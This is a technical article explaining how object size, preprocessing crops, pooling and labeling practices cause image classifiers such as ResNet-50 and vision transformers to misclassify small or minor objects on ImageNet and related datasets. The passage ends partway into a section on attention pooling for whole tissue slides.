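# Object Size and Minor Objects as Causes of Error in Image Classification

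## How an image classifier receives a photograph and how its answer is scored

An image classifier is a program that gives a photograph one name from a fixed list of categories. It can recognize a category well in general and still give the wrong name because of how a particular picture is composed. The object may fill too little or too much of the frame, or it may be a minor item in a scene about something else. Research papers on classifier mistakes contain examples of all three.

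*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives a small ant on the stem of a flower as an example of what GoogLeNet, the classifier that won the 2014 round of a yearly contest, failed to classify correctly. The ant covers so few pixels that hardly any detail of its legs or waist remains to separate it from other insects. Russakovsky and colleagues suggest that people cope by using context, for example by inferring that a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand are very likely a quill.

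In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten well-known test sets for wrong labels. Their software compares each label with the probabilities that a trained classifier assigns, and flags strong disagreements. It flagged a close-up of a small portion of an antiquated sewing machine, but the crowd workers who then checked the picture upheld its label. The picture leaves out the outline of the whole machine, and a fragment can fit several categories, even when it has plenty of pixels.

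The last picture is labeled "window screen" but also contains a plant pot. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, report that one model answered "window box (for plants)". This answer fairly describes something in the photograph but does not match the label. The difficulty is in choosing, because the picture contains two things from the list and nothing in it indicates which one the label names.

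### From pixels to a name

A classifier takes a grid of pixels and returns one number, a score, for every class on its list. The class with the highest score is the answer:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \, s_c(x)$$

where $x$ is the image and $s_c(x)$ the score of class $c$. Most classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, which leaves the winner unchanged but makes the competition between classes easy to see. If a classifier finds equally strong evidence for a window screen and a plant pot, neither can get more than half of the total, and a tiny difference decides the answer. The rule has no way to return both names, and no way to return none.

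The photograph does not reach the classifier as the camera took it. The standard preparation of a test image has two steps: software resizes the picture so that its shorter side is 256 pixels long, then cuts out the central square of 224 by 224 pixels and discards the rest. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels first shrinks to about 341 by 256. The crop then removes some 58 columns at the left and right and 16 rows at the top and bottom, so the classifier receives about 57% of the picture's area. (The resizing also changes how many pixels each object spans.)

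According to *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), resizing an image and then cropping it at the centre has been standard since AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, and takes advantage of the tendency of ImageNet's subjects to be near the middle. Some evaluations instead use ten crops, taken from five positions and mirrored, and combine the predictions. Larger inputs are also common. For example, one version of EVA-02, one of the strongest ImageNet classifiers, takes images of 448 by 448 pixels.

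AlexNet was a *convolutional network*, which slides small filters across the image, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge or a patch of texture. Later layers combine these responses over wider and wider areas, and a final layer turns the result into class scores. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a turning point because a convolutional network with 60 million parameters won the contest that year, and by 2014 almost every team was using convolutional networks. ResNet-50, a later design, is the convolutional network used most often in experiments on classifier errors.

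The *vision transformer*, described by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, replaces convolution with a transformer, the architecture that language models use. The model cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a visual token, and feeds the sequence of tokens to the transformer. Every token can draw on information from every other token, however far apart they are in the image. A 224-pixel square image yields 14 × 14 = 196 tokens with patches of 16 pixels a side, and 7 × 7 = 49 tokens with patches of 32 pixels a side.

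Both kinds of network usually learn a fixed list of classes from labelled examples. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, instead has one encoder for images and one for text, and is trained to predict whether a picture and a snippet of text belong together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how to use CLIP as a classifier. CLIP encodes the name of every class as text, encodes the picture, and picks the name that makes the most probable pair with it. The encoded names act as the weights of an ordinary classifier, so the output is again one score per class. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of those classes.

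A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and answers in words. A typical one joins an image encoder to a large language model. Qwen3-VL, for instance, joins an encoder from SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP, to the language model Qwen3. Kisel and colleagues instead call these systems multimodal large language models and use "vision-language model" only for CLIP and SigLIP.

Words are not class scores, so an evaluator has to turn the answer into a class, and there is more than one way to do it. Kisel and colleagues compare three:

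- In the *open-world* task the model names what it sees without a list, and a text encoder finds the class name nearest in meaning.
- In the *closed-world* task the prompt contains all 1,000 class names and asks for the one that best describes the main object. Models sometimes answer off the list anyway. A text encoder can rescue such answers as well, which is how "window box (for plants)" became "plant pot".
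- In the *multiple-choice* task the model picks from four options.

The choice of task affects which mistakes are possible. When the correct option was the original ImageNet label, Kisel and colleagues ensured that none of the three wrong options named another object their annotators had found in the picture. Under that rule, a model shown the window-screen photograph could not choose "plant pot". The closed-world prompt keeps "plant pot" on the list and asks for the "main object", which encourages the model to choose whatever is most prominent.

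### ImageNet and its labels

Most experiments on these errors use ImageNet-1k, the subset of ImageNet used in the yearly contest. It has 1,000 classes, including about 120 dog breeds. It contains about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers have kept the test labels private, so researchers commonly use the validation set as the test set.

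Each validation image has exactly one label. To collect candidates, the organisers sent the name of a class and its synonyms to several image search engines, in several languages. They then asked crowd workers whether each image contained an object of that class, and encouraged them to accept images regardless of clutter, partly hidden objects or the number of objects in view. So the label "window screen" means that a search for window screens returned the picture and that a convincing majority of workers found one in it. The screen may not be the main subject, and the picture may also show other classes, as many ImageNet images do. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) write in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that the search query typically fixed the label, which often does not correspond to the visually dominant object.

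The *target* is the object that the label names. The organisers also had workers draw a box around every instance of the target in all 50,000 validation images. Researchers can use these boxes to compare a classifier's mistakes with the size of the target.

Two other test sets, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, come up repeatedly. ImageNet-A (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, *Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) consists of 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, which the researchers kept because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong. ObjectNet (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, *ObjectNet*) has 50,000 images in 313 categories, showing objects against random backgrounds and from random angles. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that ImageNet shares 113 of these categories.

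### Scoring an answer

The usual score is *top-1 accuracy*, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is the same as the label:

$$\text{top-1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} [\hat y_i = y_i]$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of image $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not.

The contest's organisers recognised this weakness early. Russakovsky and colleagues describe an image labelled "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple, where an algorithm has no way to determine which one to name. The organisers therefore used *top-5* scoring, in which a program could return five classes and was counted correct if any of them matched the label. By this measure, the winning network of 2012 was wrong on 16.4% of the test images and the runner-up on 26.2%. However, most papers today report top-1 results, as Volkov and colleagues note, so a program that names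 the apple in such an image would be marked wrong.

*Multi-label scoring* deals with the problem from the other end. The classifier still gives one answer, but each image has a set of acceptable labels $L_i$, and the answer is correct if it belongs to that set:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} [\hat y_i \in L_i]$$

The best-known label set of this kind is ReaL ("Reassessed Labels"), introduced in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020). In one example, a picture of a workplace had the original label "monitor". Its ReaL labels are mouse, desk, desktop computer, lamp, studio couch, monitor and computer keyboard, and any of the seven counts as correct.

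To build these sets, Beyer and colleagues gathered candidate labels from six classifiers and added the original label. They kept the original label without a new check where every classifier agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 images, five human raters judged each candidate as present, absent or uncertain, and a statistical model combined their votes using estimates of each rater's reliability. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images had no label, so they were dropped.

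This procedure can miss inconspicuous objects. The raters could confirm a small object at the edge of a scene only if at least one of the six classifiers proposed it or the original label named it.

ReImageNet, the relabelling of the validation set that Volkov and colleagues published in August 2026, originally aimed to mark every visible object from the 1,000 classes. The team gave that up because some objects spanned only a few dozen pixels and were recognisable only from context and after zooming in, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The annotators now mark what stands out on first viewing. They also tag as "dominant" the objects that a viewer notices immediately, which depends on more than size.

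Multi-label scores are not comparable with single-label scores, because a classifier is more likely to be right when more answers are accepted. Multi-label scores from different papers are not always comparable either. Beyer and colleagues and Volkov and colleagues leave out images with no valid label, whereas Kisel and colleagues count any answer to such an image as correct. ImageNet also has near-duplicate classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", and the two 2026 papers treat each such pair as one class.

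### Recognition error, selection error and label noise

A model's answer can differ from the label for several reasons. A *recognition error* occurs when the model cannot identify the target even when it is clear which object is meant. A *selection error* occurs when the model can identify the target but names another object in the image. *Label noise* occurs when the reference labels are wrong or omit classes visible in the image.

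*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis of ObjectNet, drew the distinction between recognition and selection in different terms. It argues that the original study should have run recognition models on individual objects rather than on cluttered scenes with several objects in them. A low score on such scenes could mean that the models fail to recognise a teapot, or that they recognise it but name the table instead.

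Both definitions refer to what a model would do if the target were unmistakable, so one wrong answer is rarely enough to tell which kind of error occurred. Suppose a classifier labels the ant picture "daisy", which is also an ImageNet class. The ant's few pixels may have carried too little information to identify it, or they may have been enough but the flower scored higher. To find out, an experimenter has to change something, for example by showing the classifier the ant without the flower.

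Selection error and label noise can describe the same event. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a study of the mistakes that strong classifiers still make on ImageNet, has a category for apparent mistakes that its reviewers judged correct and added to the accepted labels. Often the model had correctly identified a different object in the image. "Plant pot" for the window-screen picture is this kind of answer. It is correct if the accepted labels include both objects, but an error if the only accepted label is the screen, and a selection error if the model can also recognise the screen.

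The sewing machine illustrates the opposite risk. Its label was right, but the classifier's probabilities favoured another label so strongly that the software of Northcutt and colleagues listed the original as a probable mistake. An audit without human reviewers would have counted the original label as wrong.

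## What the apparent size of an object is and how preprocessing changes it

The size of an object in a photograph can mean at least four things. Objects in two photographs may be the same size by one measure and very different by another, so a claim that classifiers fail on small objects is hard to check without knowing which measure it uses.

- The *object-to-image ratio* is the object's area divided by the area of the whole image.
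- The *apparent size* is the number of pixels that the object spans in the image the model actually receives, after all resizing and cropping.
- *Tokens per side*, written $S$, is the object's side length in the received image divided by the side length of one visual token.
- The *size relative to training* compares the apparent size with the sizes at which the model saw such objects while it was learning.

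The third measure has a simple formula:

$$S = \frac{o \times s}{p}$$

Here $o$ is the side of the object in the original photo, in pixels, $s$ is the factor by which the software resizes the photo, and $p$ is the side of one token, in pixels. An object that is 64 pixels wide after resizing spans four tokens with 16-pixel patches and two with 32-pixel patches. Morlier, Léonardon and Gripon (2025), in *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems*, measure a transformer's whole input in the same way, as tokens per line or column. Convolutional networks have no tokens, so $S$ does not apply to them.

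Suppose an object fills 4% of a square photo. It is 100 pixels wide if the photo measures 500 by 500, and 800 pixels wide if the photo measures 4,000 by 4,000. A model that takes photos at full size, in 16-pixel patches, gets about 6 tokens per side in the first case and 50 in the second. An ordinary ImageNet classifier gets the same thing twice, because the standard preparation shrinks both photos to 256 pixels and the object arrives about 51 pixels wide. (Commercial vision-language models have resizing rules of their own.)

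The object-to-image ratio can also change while the object's pixels stay the same. In *Beyond Resolution*, Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026) cut out objects, scaled each one so that its longer side was 256 pixels, and pasted it unchanged onto grey canvases from 256 to 1,536 pixels wide. The ratio fell from 1 to 1/36. They then compared the feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that the image encoder DINOv3 produces to summarise an image. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same object, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell to 0.77 at the largest difference in ratio. This doesn't show that the object would be misclassified, but the vectors changed without any clutter in the image or loss of detail.

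None of the four measures is a measure of detail, since software can enlarge a blurry object from 20 pixels to 200 without adding any information. Meivar and colleagues separated the effects of size and detail in a retrieval task, in which a model has to match two pictures of the same object taken from different distances. Cropping both pictures tightly and enlarging them to the same size removed more than 80% of the failures for nine of twelve models, although the distant object stayed blurrier. CLIP depended more on detail, as 41% of its failures remained.

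### Why objects are larger in training than in testing

The fourth measure matters because the software prepares training images and test images differently. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much this difference changes the apparent size of objects.

They start with a camera. Treat the object as an upright square of side $R$, facing the camera at distance $Z$. Its image has side

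$$r = \frac{fR}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length, expressed in pixels. An object twice as far away looks half as wide. Most cameras have a field of view $\theta$ between 40 and 60 degrees, and for these the focal length is close to the side of the photo in pixels:

$$f = k\sqrt{HW}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{2\tan(\theta/2)} \approx 1$$

with $H$ and $W$ the height and width of the photo. A dog one metre long and five metres away therefore spans roughly a fifth of the picture's side, whether the camera has two megapixels or forty.

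During training, the software usually cuts a random rectangle out of each photo and resizes it to a fixed square, typically 224 pixels a side, before passing it to the network. This gives the network more varied examples and trains it to recognise objects at many sizes. By default, PyTorch's *RandomResizedCrop*, a common implementation, picks a rectangle that covers 8% to 100% of the photo's area, with a width between 3/4 and 4/3 of its height.

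Write $\sigma^2$ for the share of the area that the crop covers, so that the crop's side is $\sigma$ times the photo's side. If photo and crop are both square, the software multiplies every length by $K_{\text{train}}/(\sigma\sqrt{HW})$, where $K_{\text{train}}$ is the side of the training image. The object then has the apparent size

$$r_{\text{train}} = \frac{k\,K_{\text{train}}}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{R}{Z}$$

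The size of the original photo has dropped out, and a smaller crop means a larger object. At test time the software resizes the whole photo to a side of $K_{\text{image}}$, usually 256 pixels, and cuts out the centre. The cut changes what is in view but not the size of the object, so

$$r_{\text{test}} = k\,K_{\text{image}}\cdot\frac{R}{Z}$$

Dividing one by the other removes the camera as well:

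$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma\cdot\frac{K_{\text{image}}}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

The first factor ranges from $\sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.28$ to 1, and the second is 256/224, or about 1.14. When the first factor is at its minimum, the object is about a third as wide at test time as in training.

For the average, note that the software draws the *area* evenly, which makes large values of $\sigma$ more common than small ones:

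$$\mathrm{E}[\sigma] = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1-0.28^3}{1-0.28^2} \approx 0.71$$

Multiplying by 1.14 gives a mean ratio of about 0.80, the figure Touvron and colleagues report. But about a quarter of the crops cover more than 77% of the photo, and in those the object is slightly smaller than it will be at test time.

Take a photo of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels with an object 300 pixels wide in the middle:

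| What the model receives | Object-to-image ratio | Apparent size (pixels wide) | Tokens per side (16-pixel patches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test image: resize to 256, keep the central 224 | 2.9% | 38 | 2.4 |
| Training crop of 8% of the photo | 28% | 119 | 7.4 |
| Training crop of 50% of the photo | 4.5% | 48 | 3.0 |
| Training crop of the whole photo | 2.3% | 34 | 2.1 |

The object takes up so much of the 8% crop because the crop is only 566 pixels wide before resizing. The row assumes that the crop contains the object, but a randomly placed crop of this size misses this object completely about 64% of the time and shows all of it about 3% of the time. *DeiT III* (2022), a training recipe for vision transformers, reports the same problem with random resized crops, that the labelled object is often not in the crop at all. Crops that show a whole object are larger than average, so they enlarge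 it less than the 0.80 suggests.

### Accuracy at different test sizes

If objects are too small at test time, larger test images should help, even if the network was trained only on smaller ones. Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 224-pixel crops and tested it at eight sizes. They scaled the resized photo and the central crop together, so the same part of the scene stayed in view.

| Test size (pixels) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
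|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4 |
| 128 | 65.4 |
| 224 (as in training) | 77.0 |
| 256 | 78.0 |
| 288 | 78.4 |
| 320 | 78.3 |
| 384 | 77.7 |
| 448 | 76.6 |

Accuracy peaks near the test resolution that the difference in apparent object size predicts. A mean ratio of 0.80 implies that test images should be 1.25 times larger, or 280 pixels. Averaging the inverse ratio instead gives 306 pixels, but accuracy is nearly flat between 288 and 320 pixels, so the results don't show which estimate is better. A ResNet-50 trained on 160-pixel crops even scored slightly higher on 224-pixel test images (77.3%) than the one trained on 224-pixel crops (77.0%).

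Accuracy falls again beyond the peak partly because objects are larger than they typically were in training, and partly because a larger image changes the values that reach the network's last layer. For a 224-pixel image, the final convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The network averages each of these numbers over the grid and passes the averages to the last layer, which computes the class scores. A 64-pixel image gives a grid of only 2 × 2, and an average over four positions varies more than one over 49. Touvron and colleagues found that reducing the image from 224 to 64 pixels raised the share of averages equal to zero from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 from 1.2% to 11.9%. At 448 pixels the grid is 14 × 14 and the averages vary less. In both cases the last layer receives values outside the range it learned to use.

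Larger test images also carry more detail from the photo, which could raise accuracy even without matched object sizes. As a control, Touvron and colleagues trained the network again with random crops of a fixed size, which do not enlarge objects. Accuracy then peaked at 75.2% with 256-pixel images, only 0.6 points above the 74.6% at 224 pixels. With the usual training, the gain had been 1.4 points. They conclude that the random resized crop is the main cause of the effect. That seems right for this network, though the extra detail could explain some of the remaining 0.6-point gain.

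In *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 224-pixel and 96-pixel versions of the same crops at once. Adding the 96-pixel versions lowers the average size of objects in training, which should improve accuracy at 224 pixels and reduce it at 96. Compared with networks trained on only one size, accuracy was 1.6 points higher at 224 pixels and 0.8 points lower at 96. Both changes match the prediction, but the drop at 96 pixels may instead have occurred because a small network that has to handle two sizes does worse at the harder one.

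### The fine-tuning remedy

Touvron and colleagues first tried to correct the skewed averages with a formula. They fitted a curve to the distribution at each image size and rescaled the values to match the training distribution, but accuracy did not improve.

The second remedy did work. It takes a trained network, switches to the larger test size, and continues training only the last layers, which are the classifier and the batch normalisation before the averaging step. Batch normalisation keeps activations in a steady range. The training images are the same, but the software now prepares them as it would at test time, so the objects have their test-time sizes. After this fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 reached 79.0% at 384 pixels. Fine-tuning the classifier alone gave 78.9%, so almost all of the benefit comes from adjusting the classifier.

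The method was also cheap. Training at 224 pixels and fine-tuning for 384 took 151.5 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Training at 384 pixels from the start took 348.5 hours and gave 78.2% at that size. (That second network has the usual mismatch too, and scored 78.8% when tested at 448.)

Fine-tuning the last layers for 64-pixel test images raised accuracy from 29.4% to 41.7%. A ResNet-50 trained on 64-pixel crops from the start reached 63.2% on the same images, so fine-tuning closed only about a third of the gap. This result also shows that the images contain enough information for at least 63% accuracy, and that the original network scored far lower mainly because it had learned on larger objects.

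*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy: FixEfficientNet* (2020) applied this remedy to EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks, and improved on the best ImageNet results of the time. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that combining larger test images with this fine-tuning helped across a wide range of models and training sets.

### Whether recent recipes still have the mismatch

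Most training recipes still make objects look larger in training than at test, although some have reduced the difference, for example by training on smaller images. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) compared three recipes for ResNet-50. Larger test images improved accuracy for two of them, but not for the third, which already used smaller images in training. The ResNet-50 recipe in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, also trains on smaller images. According to Morlier and colleagues, it trains on 176-pixel crops, and at test time it resizes photos to 232 pixels and keeps the central 224. With PyTorch's default crops, the formula of Touvron and colleagues then gives a mean ratio of test to training object size of 0.93 instead of 0.80. Morlier and colleagues still found the best accuracy at a test size above the training size.

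Vision transformers are usually tested at the image size used in training. Many evaluations now resize the photo's shorter side directly to 224 pixels and keep all of it instead of trimming the edges, which lowers the mean ratio to about 0.71. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) nevertheless reports small gains from this change for almost all of its models, which suggests that showing more of the scene can make up for showing it smaller. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.0% for one version that used 384-pixel images, but fell from 83.4% to 83.3% for its 224-pixel counterpart.

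The random resized crop, also called the "Inception crop", is still standard. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) trained 522 small vision transformers with different crop settings. For short training runs of 30 passes through the data, the best minimum crop area was 25% or more of the photo. For runs of 300 passes it was 5% or less, and a minimum of 2.5% gave 79.8% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for a minimum of 25%. With the usual test resizing, lowering the minimum from 25% to 2.5% also lowers the mean ratio from 0.89 to 0.78. Long training runs therefore do best with settings that increase the size mismatch, presumably because the benefit of more varied crops outweighs the harm from the mismatch.

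Chou also found that the two main software libraries implement the crop differently under the same name. PyTorch samples the crop's area uniformly, as the original description says, while TensorFlow samples its height uniformly, which favours small crops. With a minimum area of 5%, the mean ratio is about 0.79 in PyTorch and 0.70 in TensorFlow, so networks with nominally identical training recipes have learned from objects of different apparent sizes.

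*DeiT III* tested a crop that hardly changes the scale of objects. This crop resizes the photo's shorter side to the training size and then takes a square of that size. The usual random resized crop still gave better accuracy on ImageNet-1k, but the new crop did better on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection.

It is less clear how much the mismatch still lowers accuracy. *Spread Too Thin* (Bruce, 2026) tested eleven public vision transformers on images with about twice as many tokens as in training. When these larger images were made from the original photos, seven of the eleven models scored slightly higher than at their training size. When they were made by enlarging the smaller crop, which makes objects bigger but adds no detail, the gain disappeared. The largest model went from 85.8% to 86.0% with the first method and to 85.1% with the second. If matching the size of objects were enough,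 both methods should have helped. For these transformers, the gain seems to come from the extra detail, or at least to require it to outweigh the harm from the extra tokens.

That harm grows quickly with image size in a transformer. The model distributes a fixed amount of attention over all its tokens, so more tokens leave less for each. DeiT-S, a small transformer, scored 79.9% at 224 pixels but fell to 75.8% at 448 and 41.2% at 896, even with images resized from the originals. The ResNet-50 of Touvron and colleagues lost only 0.4 points between 224 and 448. Enlarging an object by enlarging the whole image is therefore riskier with a transformer than with a convolutional network.

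Mo, Atito and colleagues (2024) offer a hint in *DailyMAE* that transformers adapt to changes in apparent object size during training. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on images that grew from 160 to 224 pixels. One schedule kept the crop areas the same throughout, so objects appeared smaller at first. The other used smaller crops early on to keep the apparent size constant. The first reached 83.27% accuracy and the second 83.13%, compared with 83.21% for a run at a constant 224 pixels. But both schedules ended with 40 passes at the full size and with the usual crops, which gave the networks ample time to adjust.

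*FAVE* (September 2026) nearly removes the mismatch by cropping around the annotated box of one selected object in both training and testing. During training, it randomly varies the scale of the crop by at most 10% either way and shifts its centre by at most 20% of the box's width or height. At test time it makes no random changes. Because the method needs an annotated box even at test time, something other than the classifier has to locate the object.

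## Why objects that are too small are misclassified

A classifier can get a small object wrong for three reasons. Shrinking the photo may have destroyed the detail that identifies the object (*lost detail*). The detail may have survived, but the object contributes little when the network pools features from the whole image into one summary (*dilution*). Or the network may have seen few objects of that size in training, so it responds weakly even to detail that is there (*unfamiliar size*).

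All three get worse as the object shrinks, so a graph of accuracy against size can't separate them. Changing the picture in different ways can:

| Change to the picture | If the cause is lost detail | If the cause is dilution | If the cause is unfamiliar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop around the object in the original file and enlarge | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Crop around the object in the shrunken image and enlarge | No help | Helps | Helps |
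| Enlarge the whole shrunken image | No help | No help | Helps |
| Crop the shrunken image without enlarging | No help | Helps | No help |

A crop from the original file should help whatever the cause. If a crop from the shrunken image helps just as much, lost detail was not the problem. The last two rows distinguish dilution from unfamiliar size, because enlarging the whole image doesn't change the object's share of it, and cropping without enlarging doesn't change the object's size. Real results are harder to interpret, because the causes can combine and a crop also removes other objects that the classifier might have named.

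On ordinary ImageNet photos, the ResNet-50 of Touvron and colleagues lost 48 points of accuracy when image size fell from 224 to 64 pixels. Training on 64-pixel crops recovered about 34 of those points, so lost detail and everything else probably account for roughly 14. Dilution contributed little, because the objects' share of the picture stayed the same.

In Meivar and colleagues' retrieval task, lost detail was also the smaller problem for most models. For three networks designed to handle several scales (Swin, FlexiViT and MViTv2), blur accounted for only 8–9% of the failures. But these networks still failed in 16–25% of cases when the object filled different shares of the two pictures.

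### How pooling dilutes a small object

A ResNet-50 averages the features of a 224 × 224 pixel image over a 7 × 7 grid, so an object that occupies one cell (32 × 32 pixels) supplies 1/49 of the average, or about 2%.

The last layer is linear, which makes the effect on the class scores easy to calculate. As Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out, the score for the image equals the average of the scores that the same layer would give to each cell separately:

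$$s_c = w_c\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} h_i\Big) + b_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49}\big(w_c\cdot h_i + b_c\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the feature vector of cell $i$, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and the constant for class $c$.

Take the ant on the flower again. Suppose the ant's cell scores 20 for "ant" and 0 for "daisy", and each of the other 48 cells scores 0 for "ant" and 1 for "daisy". The averages are 20/49 = 0.41 for "ant" and 48/49 = 0.98 for "daisy", so the answer is "daisy". The ant's cell would need a score above 48 to win. If the network took the maximum instead, "ant" would win by 20 to 1. (Networks with max pooling usually take the maximum of each feature, not of each class score, but a feature that responds only to the ant likewise keeps its full strength.)

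The 2% is a simplification, since each cell of a deep network draws on a wide area of the image and cells near the ant would also respond to it. Even so, enlarging the whole image should not help (third row of the table), because the ant's share of the grid stays the same. At 448 pixels the ant covers four cells out of 196, which is still about 2%.

Karjauv uses the same identity to diagnose errors. Applying the last layer of three pretrained ImageNet classifiers to each cell separately gives a coarse map of the class that each part of the image supports. This map can contain correct evidence even when the classification of the whole image is wrong. If the ant's cell is classified as "ant", the network extracted enough detail, but that detail was lost in the averaging.

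Averaging also suits signs that spread over the whole picture, and a single false response has little effect on the result. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a network for recognising crop diseases, uses the average and the maximum in parallel, the average for diffuse conditions such as nutrient deficiency and the maximum for local ones such as scab.

Attention-based pooling replaces the equal weights with learned ones. A small network gives each cell a relevance score $u_i$, and the summary of the image is a weighted average:

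$$z = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k)}$$

If all relevance scores are equal, the summary is the ordinary average. If the ant's cell scores 4 and the other 48 score 0, the ant supplies 53% of the summary. In a grid of 8,000 cells, one cell with the same lead of 4 would supply only 0.7%, and it would need a lead of about 9 to supply half.

Attention can therefore undo the dilution, but only if the network has learned to give the object a high relevance score. If the network scores the object below the background, the object's share is smaller than in a plain average. This learning can be unstable. In *ASMIL*, Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) found that the attention weights of four methods for tissue slides kept shifting between passes through the training data. Earlier work had reported that attention can concentrate too heavily on a few places.

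A vision transformer can mix an object with its background before any pooling, because an object smaller than one visual token shares that token's vector with its background. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) compares attention maps for medical images split into 2×2 or 28×28 pixel patches. In the examples shown, the model's attention was focused and its answers were correct with the small patches, while its attention was nearly uniform and its answers were wrong with the large ones. These are a few examples from one small transformer, and smaller patches also give the model far more tokens to process.

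### A digit hidden among other digits

The most direct test of small objects predates vision transformers. In *Needles in Haystacks*, Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019) scattered handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset over a blank canvas and trained convolutional networks to detect whether an image contained a 3. Half of the images contained exactly one 3, and the other half contained none.

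Pawlowski and colleagues kept every digit at its original size of 28 by 28 pixels. To reduce the object-to-image ratio, they enlarged the canvas and added other digits to keep the clutter about equally dense.

| Canvas (pixels) | Object-to-image ratio of the 3 | Other digits in an image with a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 19.1% | 2 |
| 128 × 128 | 4.8% | 5 |
| 256 × 256 | 1.2% | 25 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.3% | 100 |
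| 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.075% | 400 |

The digits kept their original size, so the networks lost no detail. They were also the same size in training and testing, which rules out unfamiliar size as a cause. A selection error was impossible because the question named the target. Label noise cannot explain a failure either, because the procedure that placed the digits also set the labels, so every label was correct.

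With 11,276 training images for each canvas size, the best design reached reasonable accuracy at ratios above about 0.3%. Below that, accuracy was poor or no better than guessing. The threshold is approximate because the ratio changes by a factor of four from one canvas size to the next.

The best design used max pooling, so dilution by averaging can't be the whole explanation. The networks also had to learn what to detect. An image on the largest canvas contains up to 401 digits, and its label doesn't indicate which one matters. Early in training, any of them could produce the strongest response.

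More training data lowered the threshold. Pawlowski and colleagues tried six training sets, from 1,400 to 22,552 images, and the larger ones helped most at small ratios. The number of images needed for 70% or 85% accuracy rose rapidly as the ratio fell. The 0.3% threshold therefore applies to these networks when trained on about 11,000 images, and is not a fixed limit of convolutional networks.

They also varied the design of the network, in 48 combinations:

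- **Capacity.** Networks with more filters did better, especially at small ratios, perhaps because they could learn to ignore more kinds of clutter. With only about 3,000 training images, extra capacity did not help.
- **Receptive field.** This is the area of the image that can affect one cell of the final grid. Fields of 33 and 177 pixels a side, which are larger than a digit, clearly beat a field of 9 pixels, which covers only part of a stroke or curve.
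- **Pooling.** Averaging, attention, the maximum and a smooth version of the maximum did about equally well at large ratios. At small ratios the maximum was best.

Some designs failed even to fit their training images. As a check, Pawlowski and colleagues replaced the images with random noise, and every design memorised the noise. Most could not memorise the same number of digit images at small object-to-image ratios, though max pooling again performed best. The failures at these ratios are therefore partly a training problem, which a better training method might solve without any change to the images.

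### The tissue-slide counterpart

Pawlowski and colleagues repeated the test on CAMELYON, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes in which experts have outlined breast cancer metastases. They cut out squares 128, 256 and 512 pixels wide, grouped those containing metastases by how much of the square the metastasis filled, and trained networks to tell them from squares of healthy tissue. Accuracy was reasonable when the metastasis filled more than about 1% of the square, but poor or no better than chance when it filled 0.1% to 1%.

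This threshold is harder to interpret than the one for digits because each training set contained only 20 to 235 different lesions and the test squares came from a different hospital. Lost detail may also have contributed, because the squares came from a copy of the slides at an eighth of full resolution, and a metastasis that fills 0.1% to 1% of a 128-pixel square is only about 4 to 13 pixels across.

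The best design choices differed too. A receptive field of 9 pixels worked best, which suggests that the networks identified cancer by its fine texture. In the smallest band, averaging and attention did better than the maximum, though with so few lesions this could be chance. Extra capacity made less difference than it had for the digits.

### Attention pooling on whole slides

Newer systems classify whole slides, on which a metastasis can be far smaller than anything in the 2019 tests. They cut the slide into thousands of tiles at high magnification and turn each tile into a vector with an encoder pretrained on large collections of tissue images. Only the pooling and the final classifier need training on the slide labels.

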